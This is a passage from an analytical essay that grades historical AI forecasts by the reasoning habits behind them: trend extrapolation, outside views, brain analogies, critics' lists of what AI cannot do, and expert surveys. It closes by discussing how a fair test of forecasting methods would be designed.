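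Miles Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's book, published forecasts for 2017 early that year, with a probability on each, and graded them twelve months later. For three of them, he extended a graph of AI programs' scores on several dozen Atari games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester's score. He was 80% confident that the best median score would reach 300–500%, 60% confident that it would reach 400–500%, and 60% confident that the best mean score would reach 1,500–4,000%. All three forecasts were correct, and the best median score was 434%.

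Brundage (2018) reports in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that his Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. His calculation includes a minor forecast that he says he left out, and without it his score over the remaining eleven forecasts is 0.21. The three forecasts based on Atari trends average 0.12 and the other eight average 0.25, so nearly all of his advantage over answering 50% came from the Atari trends.

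Brundage's result is less impressive than it looks, because two of the three forecasts concerned the same number. Marc Bellemare, a researcher who helped him with the grading, also pointed out that the record scores came from programs using far more computing power than earlier ones. Brundage had predicted the scores correctly but had not predicted this increase in computing power. On equal compute the best median was 223%, and Bellemare thought all three forecasts would have failed. Brundage's overall score would then be 0.30, which is worse than tossing a coin.

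### Following the money and the data

JASON's advisers looked at who could afford large clusters of chips and correctly predicted that only big organisations would do cutting-edge research. Kelly looked instead at who had the most users, and was wrong to conclude that their data would keep newcomers out.

Money is useful whichever method wins, because a company that had backed the wrong design in 2015 could buy chips and hire different people in 2018, as several did. Data is useful only if the winning method needs that kind of data, and nobody in 2014 knew that this would be ordinary text from the internet. People who predicted that data would decide the winner were therefore also predicting which method would win, though they usually didn't realize it.

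Looking at who has the money helps rule builders out, but it doesn't identify the winner. In 2015 this method favored Google, but OpenAI released the first popular chatbot. OpenAI's founders had applied the method to their own plan for a non-profit at the front of the field by 2017, though they could have done so earlier.

### Using the past as a guide

Psychologists distinguish an inside view, which forecasts from the details of a case, from an outside view, which forecasts from how similar cases went. Daniel Kahneman's favourite example came from his time on a team writing a school course on decision-making. The team's members estimated that they would finish in eighteen to thirty months. One of them was then asked about similar teams he had known, and he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the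 course.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasters since the 1980s, found that the best of them start with the outside view, or how similar cases turned out, and then adjust for the details of the case at hand. This is good advice when everyone agrees on which cases are similar, but with AI they don't. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that forecasters rarely justify grouping their examples together, beyond saying that they look alike.

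Sutton and Hanson both based their predictions on the history of AI. Sutton correctly expected the kind of methods that had worked best before to keep doing so, while Hanson wrongly expected another bust because earlier AI booms had ended in one.

Hanson was generalizing from two booms about different things, which is a weak basis for a law. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of the field for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found two periods of great excitement. Between 1956 and 1973, some leading researchers hoped for human-level AI within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. Sutton had more cases, though still only four or five contests, and he could also explain why they had gone the same way. Compute keeps getting cheaper, which helps methods that rely on it more than methods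 that rely on a programmer's knowledge of a subject such as chess.

Kelly's comparison of AI with electricity and rented computers worked for a similar reason. AI has the same high fixed costs that keep the number of suppliers small in those businesses.

### Theories of intelligence

LeCun and Yudkowsky both argued from theories of what intelligence requires. LeCun's forecast that most learning would come from predicting raw data was partly right, but Yudkowsky was wrong to dismiss big computers running neural networks.

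LeCun's theory concerned the amount of information in each kind of training signal, which he could count. Yudkowsky inferred the cost of advanced AI from facts about the genome and chimpanzees, through several steps that nobody could check at the time, and one of them was wrong. Hanson objected to this style of argument in his debate with Yudkowsky. He thought people should prefer ideas that had already been used to forecast successfully, because almost any new theory can be made to fit the past.

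Tetlock's evidence supports Hanson. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored 284 experts and found that those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many small ones. The first group did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. A strict 2022 scoring of well-known futurists, taken from a list on Wikipedia, had similar results. None of them got more than about 10% of their gradable predictions right, and many leaned on one favourite idea, such as ever-accelerating growth. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about the industry he worked in, got about half right.

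But believers in scaling also applied one big idea to everything, and they predicted how advanced AI would be built better than nearly anyone, because their idea happened to be right for that decade. Tetlock's experts forecast elections, wars and economies, where no single factor dominated as compute did in AI.

### Analogies with the brain

The Human Brain Project needed almost every detail of the brain and missed its goal. Kurzweil used a detailed plan of the cortex and chose the wrong method. Hawkins mainly took from the brain the idea of a single learning procedure, and he was partly right. Sutskever argued that large networks could learn to see, and the only fact about the brain he used was that neurons are slow.

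The less a forecast drew on how the brain works, the more accurate it was. One reason is that brains prove intelligence is possible without showing the easiest way to build it, just as birds prove flight is possible without showing how best to build an aircraft. Another is that a forecast that takes only one loose idea from the brain makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Listing what AI can't do

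The failures of existing neural networks were grounds for a forecast only when there was also a reason to think those failures would last. Chollet and Marcus had both looked carefully at what networks got wrong. Chollet was right in 2019 that no existing method could approach his puzzles, but that was a claim about the present. Marcus went further in 2018, claiming that common sense lay outside deep learning's scope, and he was wrong.

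In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most successful critic in AI's history, argued that the programs of the day would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser had expected to find little of value in a critique by a specialist in Heidegger, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues came to a similar view. They add that by every reasonable measure the optimists who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

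Dreyfus and Marcus reasoned the same way half a century apart, with opposite results. The programs Dreyfus criticised followed hand-written rules, and writing more rules didn't remove the difficulty. But the errors of the neural networks Marcus criticised were shrinking steadily as the networks grew, as Baidu had shown a month before he published. A critic in 2018 could have asked whether a network ten times larger did any better on each item in Marcus's list. The answers would have supported some items, such as the tendency to invent facts, and cast doubt on others.

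Brooks had a different reason to expect failures to last. He had built robots for decades and knew how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product that works in customers' homes.

### Averaging experts

Surveys produced no clearly right or wrong predictions about who would build advanced AI, how, or at what cost, because surveyors seldom asked these questions in a form that can be graded. Surveys did better on dates at least once. Researchers polled in 2016 expected AI to be capable of about the right number of tasks by 2023, but those polled in 2022 gave future dates for things AI could already do.

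Averaging predictions removes errors that point in different directions but keeps the ones people share, which are likely when nobody gets feedback. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists conditions under which experts judge well, such as repeated tasks, problems that split into parts, and quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets hardly any of these conditions, unlike weather forecasting, which meets them all.

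Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published dates for human-level AI. Of the 62 from experts, 34% were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 39% of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

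Their conclusion may be too strong. In a later collection from the same source, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The experts and amateurs in such a collection may have made similar guesses because they talked to one another.

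Surveying many experts is still safer than relying on the boldest few. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level AI within twenty years, another 32% within fifty, and 42% later than that. The median answer was therefore 2022 at the latest, which was wrong, but by much less than the famous predictions of the period. In 2017, Brundage relied on a few optimistic experts for his forecasts about speech recognition and one especially hard Atari game, and both forecasts failed.

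### The same habits after 2019

Reasoning habits that look good only in hindsight should do worse on later questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts, though only a few specialised in AI. Teams exchanged arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

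The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by 2025. Four of the 38 tracked what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
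| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the people with the best general record did worst. Their written arguments help explain why. According to Hadshar, participants who expected slow progress pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI, including Kurzweil's, had failed, and that people impressed by recent results were neglecting the longer view. This was a reasonable outside view. Other participants answered that scaling might continue. They also relied on past cases, but used a measured curve rather than the reputation of futurists.

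The same tournament gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of a field beats general skill. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may be hopeful about their own subjects, which helps their accuracy when a field is speeding up.

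Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This supports using simple rules to forecast, though the evidence is not specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

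Accuracy on short-range questions also gave the organisers little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust, because it had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier period. Superforecasters made the same mistake with lower probabilities.

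Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based the forecasts in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* mainly on trends. He expected effective compute to grow tenfold a year, with more computing power and better algorithms each contributing a roughly threefold gain. Two years later, that forecast was roughly on track, as was his prediction that AI would outpace college graduates at knowledge work. Spending on data centres had exceeded his forecast. His clearest mistake was predicting that open-weight models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. He based that prediction on an argument about secrecy and national power rather than on a trend. His predictions of human-level AI by 2027 and a US government project to build it are unresolved.

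*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its writers graded the first months themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of software repair would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the real lead was two months at most.

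Even the 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each one equally gives a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen concerned compute, so the graders averaged by category. One measure of coding ability improved at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the forecasters' model, but 0.66 times the speed shown in a graph they had drawn incorrectly from it. Revenue growth has since sped up. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would take in $55 billion a year by 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

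Extending trends therefore went on working after 2019, best for compute and money and less reliably for particular tests.

### Why the comparison is weak

Most of these grades depend on a single fact, that neural networks kept improving as companies made them larger. Had networks stopped improving in 2018, Marcus would now look like the decade's best forecaster, and trend-watchers would look naive. Ten independent forecasts, each with an even chance of success, will all come true about once in a thousand tries, but if all ten depend on the same fact, they will all come true half the time. The correct forecasts by Sutton, Baidu's researchers and the believers in large networks should therefore count as much closer to one success than to several.

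Failed predictions are also harder to find. People still read Legg's 2009 post because he went on to co-found DeepMind. Someone else may have reasoned the same way about a technology that went nowhere, on a blog that nobody kept. The scoring of futurists has this problem too, because the scorer took the less successful names from a fixed list but added Yegge from memory. The record is also skewed because, as Muehlhauser observes, most early AI papers contain no prediction of how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

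Several forecasts were right for the wrong reasons. Legg counted on neuroscience, JASON counted on labelled data, and Brooks correctly predicted headlines about the end of deep learning, but deep learning didn't end. Counting such forecasts in favor of a way of reasoning credits it with results that came about for other reasons. Classifying forecasts by their reasoning also takes judgment. Sutton's essay could count as an argument from history, from the trend in the price of computing, or from a theory of learning, and knowing that it was right may influence how people classify it today.

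Finally, a forecaster's grade can depend on which quotation is used. Hanson's 2008 remark about "pure fantasy" makes him seem to have missed modern AI, while his 2011 remark about old methods on better hardware makes him seem to have foreseen it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon is famous for writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and in services that need personal contact. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, which he furiously denied having said. He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, so he gets the same grade with either quotation,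 though the predicted date differs.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary even more. His admirers say 86% of 147 predictions were correct, but a strict reading of the list they relied on gives 7%. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in one of his books, and thought the results surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment very inaccurate. There is no agreed standard for judging such records. A Cold Takes review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke found no clear benchmark for a good record and instead judged how hard each prediction had been.

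### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a collection completed before the outcomes were known. In 2015 the website Edge asked nearly 200 scientists, writers and artists what they thought about machines that think, and published their answers together. Scoring every answer, including those that contain no prediction, would take in the wrong predictions that people have since forgotten.

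One group of readers would pull out the claims that events could contradict and label the reasoning behind each. A second group would grade the claims without seeing the labels. Neither group should know who wrote the claims. For readers who can't avoid knowing, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the argument would seem as good if it came from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. Graders should also say in advance what would change a verdict. For the forecast that open-weight models would fade, that might be a gap of more than eighteen months that lasts through two generations of models.

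The test would need a lot of forecasts. Suppose one habit is right 60% of the time and another 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent forecasts needed from each habit is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

Testing seven habits of reasoning would require more than 650 forecasts. Edge's collection is much too small, particularly as many of its essays are about what thinking means. Forecasts about the same decade of AI are also not independent. Researchers would have to add collections from other decades and about other technologies, including some technologies that failed.

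The 2022 tournament has fewer of these problems, since its organisers recorded the questions, probabilities and participants in advance. 134 questions are still unscored, and the next group comes due in 2030. One of those is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance, and the median AI expert 9%.
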